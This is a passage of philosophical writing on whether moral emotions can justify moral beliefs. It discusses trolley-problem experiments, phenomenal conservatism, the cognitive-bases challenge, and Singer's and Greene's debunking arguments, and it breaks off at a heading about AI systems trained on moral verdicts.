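Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues later ran a much larger experiment, with 794 participants and human victims, and reported it in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025, *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*). Two volunteers, who were working with the experimenters, would receive a painful shock unless the participant redirected it to a third. Participants' answers to written dilemmas moderately predicted what they did. Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in an essay for general readers, *What a real-life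 ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*.

Being physically closer to the potential victims made no significant difference to people's choices. This is at most weak evidence against the view that a horror of close contact explains the usual verdict on the footbridge push, because a brief, safe shock is much less horrifying than a death.

Answers to written dilemmas can predict real choices years later. Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, went back to 301 people who had answered written trolley cases four or five years earlier and had them choose which strangers would lose a real payment of $1. People who had consistently minimised deaths in the written cases were about 13 percentage points more likely than others to consistently minimise lost payments. The stakes were tiny, however, and the participants did not see the people who lost money.

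The mouse study's most interesting result for a theory of intuitions may be that the students who had been readier to approve of sacrifices on paper felt less discomfort and doubt when they faced the mice, even though their ratings did not reliably predict what they did. So how people judge a written case may indicate how they would feel in a real one. But the students' discomfort, like the sweating that other researchers measured, could be either the sense that the act was wrong or a result of believing that it was.

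### Choosing and judging

Colman and colleagues object that the mouse study didn't ask anyone whether pressing the button was right, whereas most research on trolley cases asks people whether an act is right or permissible. The students who read about the mice predicted what they would do, and the other students had to choose. The same objection applies to FeldmanHall's experiment. Francis and colleagues did ask readers for a moral judgment, but compared it with what other people did in virtual reality.

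People are bad at predicting their own behaviour. Colman and colleagues cite the economist George Loewenstein, who argues that calm people underestimate how much strong feelings will affect them. People also do things they believe are wrong. Someone who kept £12 while another volunteer flinched on the screen may have thought throughout that he should spend it.

In another version of the orphanage experiment, participants could save five children's meals either by clicking a switch or by dragging a photograph of one child into the path of the threat. As with ordinary trolley cases, more people judged it permissible to click the switch than to drag the photograph. But how often participants actually did each did not differ significantly. Their judgments of rightness were still related to their behaviour.

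Bostyn and Roets did not directly dispute the distinction between judgment and behaviour. They defended their design and their use of deception, and proposed that researchers study how real dilemmas affect both judgment and behaviour. In reply to other critics, they agreed that it is worth knowing how people think about imagined dilemmas even if this does not predict what they do. Colman and colleagues are right on the main point, that what people do can change without any change in how the act seems to them.

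In a 2014 experiment by Gold, Pulford and Colman about quiz contestants who might lose their winnings, people's moral judgments differed depending on whether the case was imagined or real. This suggests that moral judgments, and not just conduct, can change when a case is real. But facing a real case may change what people feel, what they know or both, and only a change due to feeling would support sentimentalism.

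Spectators would be better subjects than participants, because they have nothing to gain. Suppose some people watched a recording of a man keeping his £20 while another volunteer received the shocks, and others read a full account of the same events, including how much each shock hurt. Both groups would know the events were real. If keeping the money seemed worse to the viewers than to the readers, and the difference disappeared among viewers who felt little, that would be good evidence that emotion contributes to the intuition. A rationalist could still say that the viewers had noticed something the account left out, but the experimenters could add it to the account and repeat the experiment.

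### Which condition is better for judging?

One reason to trust the judgments people make when facing a real case is that descriptions leave things out. In the experiment with human victims, some participants gave reasons that don't arise in standard trolley cases. Bostyn quotes one who thought the single volunteer was "already unlucky to be sitting alone", whereas the other two had each other. Others preferred to leave it to fate because they did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim. When participants faced the same choice again after watching the volunteers receive the shocks, about a third changed their decision, mostly to share out the pain more fairly.

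A reader can consider such things too, if someone writes them down. These cases therefore show that short descriptions can mislead, but not that a good judge has to feel anything. The argument for engagement needs examples like that of Fred, who already knew how much slaves suffered before he watched *Roots*. If his new view was an improvement, he learned something from his engagement that he had not learned from the facts. But we need a reason besides his engagement to call it an improvement, since films can also change people's minds for the worse.

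FeldmanHall's experiment provides a good argument for judging from a distance. Almost everyone who read the description said they would give up the money to protect the other volunteer, and most of us would say that a person should. The people who could win £200 were in a worse position to judge, if they judged at all, because they stood to gain from deciding that a few shocks did not matter.

Engagement can also favour whoever happens to be in view. In the virtual footbridge case, the five people shouted for help before the participant chose, but the large man shouted only if she pushed him. If he had begged for his life before she chose, fewer people might have pushed, although the moral facts would have been the same.

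Detached judges can be biased as well. A reader faces no consequences for saying that she would give up £20 or refuse to shock a mouse, and Bostyn and colleagues suggest that a wish to appear virtuous may influence written answers more than it influences real choices.

These arguments for distance are objections to self-interest and favouritism rather than to feeling. Hume's common point of view removes the judge's own interest but still requires sympathy with everyone affected. A novel reader or film viewer can come close to this, because she is engaged and has nothing to gain. But the author chose whose suffering to show, so she would also have to imagine the case from the other side. In the footbridge case, this means imagining the fall as the man would experience it and the approaching trolley as each of the five would. Someone who managed this would be less biased than either the reader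 or the participant in the headset, but she might be equally horrified by pushing the man and by doing nothing. If so, she would need something besides the strength of her feelings to decide.

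## Whether an emotion can justify a moral belief

Suppose Anna hears that a colleague, Martin, mocked a trainee in front of the team until she cried. Anna is angry, the mockery seems wrong to her, and she comes to believe that it was wrong. But the rumour is false, and she heard it from a man she knows to be a liar. A month later she reads an investigator's careful report that Martin has now done this to a different trainee. This time the story is true, and she is just as angry as before.

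Whether Anna's anger gives her any reason to believe that Martin acted wrongly depends partly on how often such anger is right. But first we need to ask whether an emotion is the kind of state that can justify a belief at all. A headache doesn't seem to be that kind of state, even if Anna got one whenever somebody behaved badly.

### The argument from phenomenal conservatism

Huemer defends intellectual intuitions with a principle called phenomenal conservatism, and Kauppinen applies the same principle to emotions:

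1. If it seems to you that something is so, you have some justification for believing it, unless you have sufficient reason to doubt it.
2. When you have a moral emotion, something seems right or wrong to you.
3. So a moral emotion gives you some justification for the matching moral belief, unless you have sufficient reason to doubt it.

A defeater is a reason that removes or weakens this justification. Examples from perception support the first premise. If it vividly seems to a walker that there is a bear in front of her, nobody would criticise her for believing it, even if she has never checked that her eyes are reliable. Merely wishing for a bear, or imagining one, would not justify her in believing that one is there. The second premise is the sentimentalist claim about intuitions, and it requires a theory on which emotions present their objects as being a certain way.

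The principle covers seemings of every kind, so it gives emotional and intellectual intuitions equal standing. A rationalist who relies on it, as Huemer does, can't dismiss Anna's anger just because it is an emotion. He has to deny that anger is a seeming or point to a defeater. Kauppinen accepts that emotions have more defeaters than other intuitions, because self-interest, mood and the wording of a story influence them more easily. An emotional intuition can therefore deserve less weight than an intellectual one, even though the principle gives them the same standing.

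Harrison (2020), in *The prospects of emotional dogmatism*, argues that the principle is too generous. In an example from Brady, an interviewer's bad feeling about a job candidate makes the candidate seem untrustworthy. Harrison adds that the feeling may come from an unconscious bias against women. It is hard to believe that such a feeling justifies the interviewer's distrust. A defender of the principle can reply that it provides only a little justification, which further evidence would easily defeat.

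Harrison answers with a case about forgetting. Someone who badly wants to be liked starts to feel joy whenever anyone remembers her name, as if this were very good for her. While she knows that the joy comes from wishful thinking, it doesn't justify her in believing that being remembered is very good for her. If she later forgets where the joy came from, she no longer has a defeater, so the principle implies that her joy now justifies the belief. But forgetting a reason for doubt shouldn't put anyone in a better position to believe something.

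This is a good objection to the first premise, but it applies to more than emotions. A prospector's desire for gold may make a yellowish pebble look like gold to him, and wishful thinking could presumably influence intellectual seemings too. Some philosophers have tried to repair the principle for perception. Matthew McGrath proposes that a seeming justifies a belief immediately only if it doesn't arise from another seeming by something like inference. The prospector's seeming fails this test because he first sees a yellowish pebble and then jumps to the conclusion that it is gold. Harrison argues that most or all emotions fail it too, since they arise from what people have already seen or heard.

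Elijah Chudnoff proposes another fix, which requires that you also seem to be aware of whatever makes your belief true. Harrison replies that if the value itself makes the belief true, the biased interviewer meets this requirement, because he seems to be aware of the candidate's dishonesty. If all the underlying facts together make it true, hardly anyone meets the requirement, since someone can be in awe of a painting without being aware of everything that makes it beautiful.

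Harrison concludes that the way emotions feel does not enable them to justify beliefs immediately, but leaves open that emotions justify beliefs with the help of other mental states. Rationalists should hesitate before using this conclusion against sentimentalists. If Anna had an intellectual intuition that Martin's mockery was wrong, it would also arise from what she had heard about him, so McGrath's test might exclude it too. An intellectual intuition about a general principle would be more likely to pass.

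### Anger that rests on a rumour

Anna can't be angry about the mockery unless she has seen it, heard of it or imagined it. An emotion's cognitive base is the mental state it responds to. According to the cognitive-bases challenge, an emotion can at most pass on the justification its base provides. Anna had no reason to believe the liar, so her anger at his story gives her no reason to believe Martin did anything wrong.

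Cowan, in *Epistemic Sentimentalism and Epistemic Reason-Responsiveness*, accepts this verdict but denies that emotions only pass justification on. After reading the investigator's report, Anna has good reason to believe that Martin mocked the trainee and that the trainee was humiliated. Anna also cares about the trainee, but neither her concern nor her beliefs about what happened include the claim that Martin did wrong. When her anger presents the mockery as wrong, it gives her a new justification for believing that it was, though it couldn't do this without her justified beliefs about the facts. Cowan compares this to the view that minds depend on brains but are still something new.

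Cowan concedes that emotions are then not a source of immediate justification. He also admits in a note that a plain moral judgment might emerge from the same facts and concerns just as well as an emotion does, unless the way an emotion feels is what justifies. This is a large concession, because Harrison's objections are directed at the idea that the feeling justifies. Without that idea, a rationalist can accept Cowan's account and replace the anger with an intellectual seeming.

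Milona and Naar, in *Sentimental Perceptualism and the Challenge from Cognitive Bases*, consider what sentimentalists would have to accept in order to keep the comparison with perception. Robert Roberts tries to save it by pointing out that some perceptions depend on beliefs too. A person may stare at a camouflaged rabbit and not see it until someone tells her it is there. Milona and Naar warn against this reply. If Anna needed prior moral thoughts to become angry, as the viewer needs the idea of a rabbit, those thoughts would need a justification of their own, and her anger would not be the original source of her moral knowledge. They recommend five other commitments:

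1. An emotion's base may involve concepts even if the emotion's own evaluation does not.
2. An emotion is connected to a value through its base much as sight is connected to a shape through light on the retina.
3. An emotion justifies a belief without inference only if its object produced the base mechanically, without anyone's beliefs in between.
4. Basic emotions evolved to respond to signs of value, whether real or imagined.
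5. An emotion about an imagined act presents what would be wrong, not what is wrong.

The second commitment answers an objection from Ralph Wedgwood. He would say that Anna's beliefs about the mockery, together with her tendency to get angry at such things, fully explain her anger, so wrongness has no part in causing it. Milona and Naar reply that light on the retina and the workings of the visual system seem to explain just as fully why a jar looks round. But the jar's shape is still a cause, since a square jar would not have looked round. Anna would have been equally angry if Martin had chosen different insults, so her anger depends on something more general than his exact words. Milona and Naar think this could be a moral reason, such as a reason to protest. But it could also be humiliation, which a psychologist can describe without moral terms. Their reply therefore shows only that wrongness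 might cause anger by way of beliefs.

The third commitment comes from Kendall Walton's work on photographs. Walton argues that we actually see past events in photographs, because a camera records a scene mechanically, whereas a drawing depends on what the artist believed was there. Milona and Naar think memory resembles a photograph and a belief acquired from another person resembles a drawing. So if Anna had watched Martin mock the trainee, her anger could justify her moral belief directly. Because she read about it in the report instead, she has to infer that he acted wrongly, using her anger and her belief about what he did as premises, perhaps with the assumption that her anger is a good sign of wrongness when she has the facts right.

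Applied to Anna, the two accounts give these results.

| How Anna learns of the mockery | Does her anger justify her belief that Martin acted wrongly? Cowan | Milona and Naar |
|---|---|---|
| A known liar tells her | No | No |
| A usually reliable friend tells her, but is mistaken | Yes, though the belief is false | Yes, by inference, though the belief is false |
| She reads the investigator's true report | Yes | Yes, by inference |
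| She sees it happen | Yes | Yes, without inference |

Anna would have good reason to trust the friend, even though the friend is mistaken, so she could be justified in believing that Martin acted wrongly. This means that when anger at a false rumour fails to justify a belief, the rumour's falsity is not the reason. Anna still would not know that Martin acted wrongly, because he didn't.

### Asking for reasons

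We can ask someone why they are angry and expect them to defend their anger, but it would make no sense to ask them to defend seeing a postbox as red. Brady and others infer from this that emotions are more like judgments than perceptions, and so can't be a foundation for moral knowledge.

Cowan grants that emotions need reasons, but points out that some other seemings may need them too. A suspect might seem guilty to a detective because he believes, without good grounds, that her alibi is false. We can ask him why she seems guilty, and his impression doesn't justify him in believing that she is. Cowan's main reply, however, is that emotions don't have to be perceptions. They can need reasons, unlike perceptions, and still provide new justification, as perceptions do.

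This raises the question of whether an emotion can justify itself. Anna's anger supports her belief that Martin acted wrongly, and this belief would be a good reason for anger. Cowan answers that her anger doesn't justify itself, because the belief has only the support it received from the anger and can't add to it. An emotion can justify a belief without being able to justify itself, just as a judge can sentence other people but has no authority to sentence herself.

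If someone asks Anna why the mockery justifies her anger, she may say that it was wrong, which she may know only through her anger. Cowan replies that a person can be justified without being able to show it. Most people are justified in believing that everything is identical to itself, though few could argue for it without circularity. In his view, the correct answer may simply be that the mockery justifies her anger. This answers the charge of circularity, but a bigot could say the same about his contempt for foreigners, so sentimentalists still need another way to tell which emotions justify moral beliefs.

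### Is anger only a stand-in for the facts?

One objection is that the facts justify a moral belief and the emotion only stands in for them. If a friend asks Anna why she thinks Martin acted wrongly, "because he mocked her until she cried" is a much better answer than "because I'm angry." Similarly, we say that a dog is dangerous because it is rabid, not because we are afraid of it. Cowan traces objections of this kind to Deonna and Teroni.

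Brady reaches a similar conclusion by considering attention. An emotion keeps a person's attention on its object, which helps her look for reasons for and against her first reaction. Emotions therefore, he argues, "raise, rather than silence, the justificatory question". On this view, Anna's anger should lead her to find out what Martin did, and she should base her moral belief on what she finds. This would have served Anna well with the rumour, because she would have learned by asking a few questions that nobody had mocked the trainee.

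In *Taking the Perceptual Analogy Seriously*, Milona (2016) replies to Brady that anger by itself tends to make people retaliate, and that only careful people stop to check it. Animals feel many of the same emotions and never check them. Milona adds that vision also directs our attention, but nobody concludes that we must learn about the visible world in some other way. Brady also objects that emotions react to slight evidence, because overreacting is safer than missing something important, so we need something more discriminating to correct them. Milona answers that new facts often correct them without any separate evaluation. If you step on someone's toe, he will probably stop being angry when he sees that you tripped.

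Cowan expects people to cite the facts even if their emotions help to justify their beliefs. If Anna mentioned only her anger, her friend would ask what she was angry about. People in a moral discussion may also want to know whether she understands why the act was wrong. A person can be justified in believing that an act was wrong without understanding why.

Sentimentalists can add that the facts about the mockery don't include whether it was wrong, and Huemer agrees that no moral belief follows from such facts alone. Anna needs something to connect them to wrongness. If she already believes that it is wrong to humiliate people, she can infer that Martin acted wrongly without relying on her anger. Emotion matters more for someone like the utilitarian who watched *Roots*, because his principles permitted slavery.

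### Learning from imagined cases

It seems you can learn whether pushing a man off a bridge is wrong just by imagining it, but the final test of what happens to a laptop that falls off a table is to let one fall. Milona (2023), in *Armchair Evaluative Knowledge and Sentimental Perceptualism*, calls this the armchair challenge to anyone who compares emotions with perceptions. You can know by sight that there is an apple on the table partly because the apple causes your experience. When you only imagine the push, there is no actual wrong to cause your horror.

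The challenge is more about knowledge than justification. According to phenomenal conservatism, if the push seems wrong to you when you imagine it, you have some justification for believing that it would be wrong. But a man whose brain injury makes him hallucinate an apple could also be justified in believing that there is an apple in front of him. If there happened to be one, he would be right by luck, and he wouldn't know it was there, because knowledge requires a connection between the belief and the fact that isn't lucky.

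Milona looks for the connection in the origin of our emotions and desires:

1. Emotions and desires can respond to real values. A hiker who finds a stranger with a deep gash wants to help. She would also want to help if the stranger had a snakebite, but not if he had only a slight cut. What her desire depends on is a reason to help, not a particular injury.
2. Detecting such reasons was useful to our ancestors, so evolution favoured emotions and desires that did so.
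3. The same dispositions respond to imagined situations, which helps people plan.
4. So when an act seems wrong to someone who imagines it, and it would in fact be wrong, this need not be luck.

The argument assumes that values can cause things and that evolution selected emotions for detecting values as well as for producing useful behaviour. Both assumptions are controversial, and Milona presents them only as grounds for cautious optimism.

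On this account, much of what we learn from imagined cases is true only because of how our world happens to be. For example, we can learn that stamping on people's toes is normally wrong, but it wouldn't be wrong in a world where it was a painless greeting. Rationalists, by contrast, usually think that moral reflection reveals truths that could not have been otherwise.

Milona has also changed his mind about the last of the five commitments. He now leans towards the view that anger at an imagined act presents it as actually wrong. This would be a slight illusion, he thinks, which people correct without effort because they know they are imagining. On either view, they learn that such an act would be wrong.

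Sentimentalists could use this result to deal with the rumour. Anna would probably have been angry at the liar's story even if he had told it as fiction. Her anger can therefore justify her in believing that if Martin mocked a trainee like that, he acted wrongly. The liar gave her no reason to believe that Martin did so, but the investigator's report does, and she can then infer that he acted wrongly. Her anger supports the same conditional belief in both cases. The cognitive-bases challenge then affects only her belief about Martin, not her belief about that kind of act. However, this account makes her belief about Martin an inference, even though it may not feel like one.

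### If wrongness depends on our responses

Wedgwood's objection and the armchair challenge both arise from treating wrongness and anger as separate things that something has to connect. The connection is easier to explain if wrongness is response-dependent. Kauppinen defines wrongness by what people would disapprove of from Hume's common point of view. On this definition, wrongness doesn't have to cause Anna's anger for her anger to be evidence of it. Her anger is evidence to the extent that she is close to that point of view. She would be close to it if she had the facts right, would be just as angry with a friend who did the same, and wasn't just in a bad mood.

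Kauppinen argues that the usual defeaters disappear for someone who fully reaches this standpoint, because her interests no longer influence her, her factual beliefs are true, and anyone else who reaches it will agree with her. That agreement is doubtful if Prinz is right that well-informed people can differ in temperament. Prinz's own theory makes the connection even closer, because what is wrong depends on Anna's own lasting sentiments, and her anger is a sign of what they are.

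Even if wrongness is response-dependent, Anna's anger at the rumour doesn't justify believing that Martin did wrong. Someone taking the common point of view must have true beliefs about what happened, so they wouldn't disapprove of Martin for something he didn't do. On Prinz's theory, too, her anger would show that she disapproves of humiliating people, but not that Martin had humiliated anyone. Response-dependence also doesn't make emotion the only evidence of wrongness, since Anna could learn from a trustworthy friend what impartial people would disapprove of.

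### Weighing intuitions against principles

Suppose Anna has always believed that managers may criticise people as harshly as they like, provided it improves their work. According to the investigator's report, the trainee's work did improve. Her principle now implies that Martin did nothing wrong, but she is still angry. Many philosophers would advise her to seek reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting her principles and her verdicts on cases until they fit together.

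Kauppinen mentions that the utilitarian Peter Singer would keep intellectual intuitions about principles and reject emotional ones about cases. If the argument from phenomenal conservatism works, this policy needs further defence. Kauppinen thinks that even someone who rejects immediate justification can give an emotional intuition some initial credibility in this process. Anna may have a good reason to discount her anger, for example if she envies Martin's promotion. But being anger is not enough to discount it, so if she finds no other reason to do so, she has some reason to revise her principle.

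A person may be right to overrule an emotion. Milona describes a man who wanders onto a cycle path and gets angry when a cyclist shouts at him to move. He quickly decides that his anger is mistaken, because he believes that it is good to look out for other people's safety. Milona argues that this belief may itself rest on the man's emotional responses to many earlier cases, even though he seems to be using reason to correct an emotion. Similarly, we trust our general belief that strawberries are red over a glimpse of one that looks purple. People can also discount an emotion because they know they felt it in conditions that make emotions less reliable, such as when they were drunk or being criticised.

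This makes it harder to count the evidence. If Anna formed a principle against humiliation from ten occasions on which she was angry, the principle and the ten reactions are not eleven independent pieces of evidence, because a bias that affected all ten reactions would affect the principle too. Support from a different source, such as the testimony of former trainees, would add more than the principle does.

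Anna should also be careful about cases in which she feels no emotion. In a 2013 article, András Szigeti points out that people rarely feel guilty about harm that many of them cause together, such as pollution. Milona accepts this and suggests that we can still work out that polluting is wrong. We learn from our emotions that people's welfare matters, and it may be part of the concept of morality that we have strong reasons to promote everyone's welfare. If so, a lack of guilt about pollution is not an intuition that polluting is permissible, and it shouldn't count against a principle that forbids polluting.

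## Debunking arguments and the case that trained emotions track reasons

Even if emotions can justify moral beliefs, the horror people feel at the footbridge push may not justify believing that the push is wrong. A debunking argument is an attempt to discredit a belief by explaining why people hold it, without showing that it is false. Suppose a woman learns that she distrusts her neighbour only because a hypnotist told her to. The neighbour may still be dishonest, but her distrust no longer gives her any reason to think so.

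### Singer's and Greene's argument

Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, points out that for most of our evolutionary history people lived in small groups and could hurt one another only at close range, by hitting, pushing, strangling or using a stick or stone. He thinks we evolved quick emotional responses to violence of that kind. Killing someone by diverting a train has been possible for only a century or two, which is too short a time for evolution to have produced a response to it. Drawing on Greene's experiments, he argues roughly as follows:

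1. People condemn the push but accept turning the switch because only the push arouses a strong negative emotion.
2. It does so because evolution shaped us to react to close, personal violence.
3. Whether a killing is close and personal makes no moral difference.
4. So the emotion responds to something morally irrelevant.
5. So the intuition that the push is wrong deserves no weight.

Singer concludes that there is no point in looking for a principle that justifies treating the two cases differently. One popular candidate, that the push uses the man as a means, conflicts with most people's judgement of another case. In that case, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley will stop only because it hits a large man lying on the loop. Turning the switch uses him as a means too, yet most people accept it. Singer also rejects reflective equilibrium, because a theory adjusted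 to fit such intuitions would mostly reflect our evolutionary past.

Step 2 contributes less than it seems to. Evolution also gave us eyesight, and we don't distrust eyesight for that reason. Hauskeller (2015) doubts step 2 because it is hard to see what evolutionary purpose a reluctance to kill strangers could have served. Singer could answer that we evolved an aversion to violence within our own group, and that this aversion extends to strangers. Greene also once suggested that the response is innate, but now thinks people mostly learn their aversion to such violence. His change of view doesn't undermine the argument, because steps 3 and 4 don't depend on where the emotion came from.

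### Berker's objection

The philosopher Selim Berker objected in 2009 that neuroscience adds nothing to this argument. If Singer and Greene infer that an intuition is unreliable just because it is emotional or evolved, the inference is bad. If they rely on step 3 instead, they are using their own moral intuition about what matters, which they could have consulted without brain scans.

Greene replied in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker* (Greene 2010), which he called a work in progress. He compares his argument to one about juries. Research shows that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions in capital cases. To conclude that some of these decisions are unfair, we must add the premise that race ought to make no difference, which no experiment can show. But we also need the research, because without it we might not know that race was affecting the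 decisions.

Greene's equivalent of the jury research is his trapdoor experiment, which had four versions, each read by a different group.

| How the bystander makes the man fall | Share who found it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Pushes him with bare hands | 31% |
| Pushes him with a pole | 33% |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch beside him | 59% |
| Opens the trapdoor with a switch somewhere else | 63% |

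The verdicts depended on whether the bystander's own muscles supplied the force that struck the man, which Greene (2009), in *Pushing moral buttons*, calls personal force. Touching the man or standing near him made no significant difference, so physical closeness does not explain the verdicts. Greene says hardly anyone, utilitarian or not, would defend personal force as morally important.

This answers the charge that science contributes nothing to the argument, though the scientific evidence here comes from a questionnaire. Greene agrees that his argument does not need brain scans, so Berker is right about neuroscience in the narrow sense.

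The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than step 5. Of those who read about the nearby trapdoor, 41% rejected using it, compared with 69% who rejected the push. Personal force therefore accounts for only about two-fifths of the opposition to pushing. If personal force is morally irrelevant, pushing the person and using the trapdoor are morally alike, but both could be wrong.

Greene also found that personal force affects people's verdicts only when the harm is intended. This helps him with a case devised by the philosopher Frances Kamm, in which five people are sitting on a giant turntable in the trolley's path. A bystander can push the turntable to swing them clear, but it will crush someone standing nearby. Kamm thinks that pushing it is permissible, although the bystander uses his muscles, and Greene can explain this by saying that the death is a side effect. But then people are responding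 to a combination of force and intention, something like a deliberate attack, and it is much less obvious that this combination is morally irrelevant than that force alone is.

### Does the argument spare utilitarianism?

A utilitarian who thinks the bystander should push the man also relies on intuitions, for example that five deaths are worse than one. Singer suggests that this is a rational intuition and not a product of evolution. Evolution selects for concern for relatives and for people who return favours, but much less for concern for human beings in general. He compares the intuition to the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick's axiom that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than anyone else's.

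This axiom is about how to compare people's good, and it doesn't imply that anything is good or bad. Utilitarians also need a claim such as "suffering is bad", and evolution may explain rather well why we believe it. Pain feels awful, and animals that avoid it are more likely to survive. If an evolutionary origin were enough to discredit the horror at the push, it would also discredit the intuition that suffering is bad.

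Hauskeller objects to Singer that from the point of view of the universe nobody's good matters, and that a psychopath could reasonably conclude this. The psychopath's indifference suggests that impartiality alone gives nobody a reason to save the five, since someone who cares about no one is also impartial. It doesn't show that the psychopath's conclusion is true.

The utilitarian would do better to drop the appeal to evolution and argue only that the opposing intuitions respond to morally irrelevant features. The intuition that suffering is bad seems to respond to suffering itself, which almost everyone thinks matters. However, Berker notes that opponents of utilitarianism accuse it of overlooking relevant features, such as the fact that the man who dies is not one of the people who benefit. Whether the argument spares utilitarianism therefore depends on which features matter morally, which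 the two sides already disagreed about.

### Emotion as a learning system

In a 2014 article the philosopher Peter Railton took a more favourable view of moral intuition. According to Greene's *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (2017), Railton treats the emotions behind it as products of a flexible learning system that draws on a lifetime of experience. He imagines a lawyer defending a man accused of murder. Her evidence is strong, but she increasingly senses that she is losing the jury. She drops her usual detached style, speaks from the heart and wins. Her feeling came from things she had learned from people over many years, though at first she could hardly have said what they were.

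The simplest model of such learning gives each kind of action a value and corrects it after each experience:

new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the learner expected. Suppose a small child starts to shove other children to get their toys. At first she has no feeling about shoving, so its value is 0. Each time, the other child cries and an adult is angry, which we can count as an outcome of −10. With a learning rate of 0.5, her first three shoves have these effects:

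1. 0 + 0.5 × (−10 − 0) = −5
2. −5 + 0.5 × (−10 + 5) = −7.5
3. −7.5 + 0.5 × (−10 + 7.5) = −8.75

The error halves each time because the result surprises her less. By the end, the thought of shoving someone feels bad before she has done anything. With a higher learning rate she would learn faster, but a single unusual result would also change her feelings more.

If moral emotions develop this way, they can reflect many past cases without the person inferring anything from her beliefs. That gives sentimentalists an alternative to May's view that quick moral verdicts come from unconscious reasoning.

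Railton applies the idea to the brother and sister in the incest experiment. He thinks people may have good reason to keep condemning them, because the couple risked damaging their relationship. The feeling against incest may reflect what people have learned about such risks.

Greene thinks this is plausible, but elsewhere he describes a half-brother and half-sister in Britain who met as adults and fell in love. Suppose both have been sterilized, so they can't pass on a genetic disease. They also have no childhood bond to spoil. Many people feel the same revulsion at this couple, although most of the reasons that would justify it are missing. So a well-trained emotion that is a good guide in one case can mislead us in another that feels the same.

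### What the emotion has to learn from

Greene says that a good intuition requires good data (a representative set of cases) and a good trainer (feedback that matches what matters). In his view, the footbridge case fails the first requirement. The child's −8.75 is attached to shoving itself, because shoving nearly always hurts people, so it does not change when a philosopher stipulates that this one push will save five lives.

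He compares this to an experiment with rats that have learned to press a lever for food. Under some conditions, a rat that has eaten until it wants no more will still press the lever. Its training was "model-free", which means that it attached a value to the action without representing the result. A rat with a model of what the lever does would see no reason to press it.

Railton describes a case that seems to count against this comparison. A terrorist with a bomb is about to board a bus, and the only way to save the passengers is to push an innocent person into him, which will kill both of them. In Railton's informal surveys, most people approved of the push. Perhaps their emotions respond to the whole situation and not just to the push. Greene answers that the push may still arouse a negative emotion, which people easily override here. The surveys recorded only verdicts, so they don't show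 which explanation is right.

The comparison with rats also gives Greene a new reason to think that his argument spares utilitarianism. He admits that utilitarians rely on bare evaluations, such as that happiness is good, but says that these attach to goals rather than to types of action. In *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (2014), he likewise argues that a better understanding of moral psychology favours some forms of consequentialism, the view that only consequences ultimately make acts right or wrong. But a model shows only which actions lead to which results. Someone could use one to work out how to keep a promise or avoid betraying a friend, and could value doing so for its own sake. The contrast may show that horror is inflexible, but it does not show that only consequences matter.

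Good feedback is often missing in real life too. A victim's distress, other people's anger or gratitude, and what later happens to the people involved can all train a moral emotion. But a factory manager who pollutes a river may never meet the people downstream. Animals can object to how we treat them only through signs we may miss, and people who are not yet born cannot react at all. In such cases, people may feel nothing about the harm they cause because no feedback has corrected their emotions.

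In other cases people get plenty of feedback, but from people who reward the wrong feelings. Someone who grows up among people who despise a minority learns that they welcome her contempt for it and resent her sympathy. Her emotions become very good at predicting what her own group rewards. She may also avoid members of the minority, and so miss the pleasant surprises that would correct her feelings about them. Railton suggests that many Americans changed their minds about same-sex marriage because they discovered that relatives, friends and colleagues were gay. Greene agrees, but points out that prejudice against gay people is unusual in this respect. Gay children are often born to hostile parents, whereas white parents with racial prejudices do not unexpectedly find that their child is Black.

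For this reason Greene trusts moral intuitions about everyday conduct within a group, such as lying and stealing, more than intuitions about disputes between groups. If two groups have contradictory intuitions, at least one group is mistaken, unless a relativist like Prinz is right.

The reliability of moral intuitions is also hard to measure. *The epistemic value of intuitive moral judgements* (Musschenga, 2010) describes an experiment in which people chose among four apartments. The researchers could tell who had chosen well because they had given one apartment mostly good features. Doctors who agree that a donated heart should go to the patient who needs it most could test their intuitions in a similar way. But people who disagree about the genetic modification of animals have no agreed standard for a correct answer. Railton's account shows how emotions could come to track moral reasons,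 but we can't find out whether they do unless we already know what some of those reasons are.

### When an intuition needs support

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong lists five conditions under which an intuition cannot justify a moral belief without support from other beliefs. Kauppinen's claim that the usual defeaters disappear when we take up Hume's common point of view fits some of these conditions better than others.

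| Condition | Effect of the common point of view |
|---|---|
| The person is partial | Removes the influence of her own interests and attachments |
| Others disagree, and nothing independent shows who is better placed to judge | Brings agreement among people who reach it, unless their temperaments still differ |
| Emotion clouds her judgment | Removes moods and earlier grudges |
| The circumstances encourage illusions, as when the wording of a case sways her | Helps only partly, as Kauppinen concedes |
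| The belief comes from an unreliable or disreputable source | Helps if the source was bias or false information |

A sentimentalist has to read the third condition narrowly. If it counted every emotion as clouding judgment, no emotional intuition could be justified without further support, and anyone who accepted the condition would already be assuming that sentimentalism is false. The condition more reasonably applies to feelings that have nothing to do with the act, such as irritation after a bad night's sleep.

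Group prejudice is a hard test for Kauppinen's claim. Greene changes Railton's courtroom story so that a skilful prosecutor gets an innocent man convicted by appealing to the jury's prejudices. Suppose Anna is on that jury, and the defendant belongs to a minority that her community distrusts. She is calm and has nothing to gain from the verdict. The other jurors come from her community and agree with her. She sincerely tries to imagine how the man has affected everyone around him, and he still strikes her as cruel and guilty.

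By Kauppinen's definition, Anna has not reached the common point of view, because she is wrong about the facts and is influenced by how the man differs from her. So her mistake doesn't refute Kauppinen's claim, but the claim doesn't help her, because she thinks she has done what he recommends. She cannot find her mistake by examining her feelings, and the other jurors' agreement makes it harder to notice.

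She could find it in other ways, such as asking whether the same evidence would convince her if the defendant came from her own street, reading the research on how race affects verdicts, or talking to people who share his background. These checks would provide the support from other beliefs that Sinnott-Armstrong requires.

Kauppinen could reply that the checks only remove a reason for doubt, and that an emotion which passes them still provides the justification. If someone warns you that the lighting in a shop is odd, you may take a shirt to the window, but you still learn its colour by looking. This is a fair reply, but it means people who know they may be prejudiced should check before they rely on their emotions about members of other groups.

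Musschenga proposes a less demanding standard. He argues that people may rely on their intuitions if they can show that they are aware of possible distortions and are willing to reconsider when there is evidence of them. Anna could meet this standard and still convict an innocent man, because nobody else on her jury is likely to show her evidence of distortion and she would have to look for it herself.

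## Verdicts given without feeling, and AI systems trained on them

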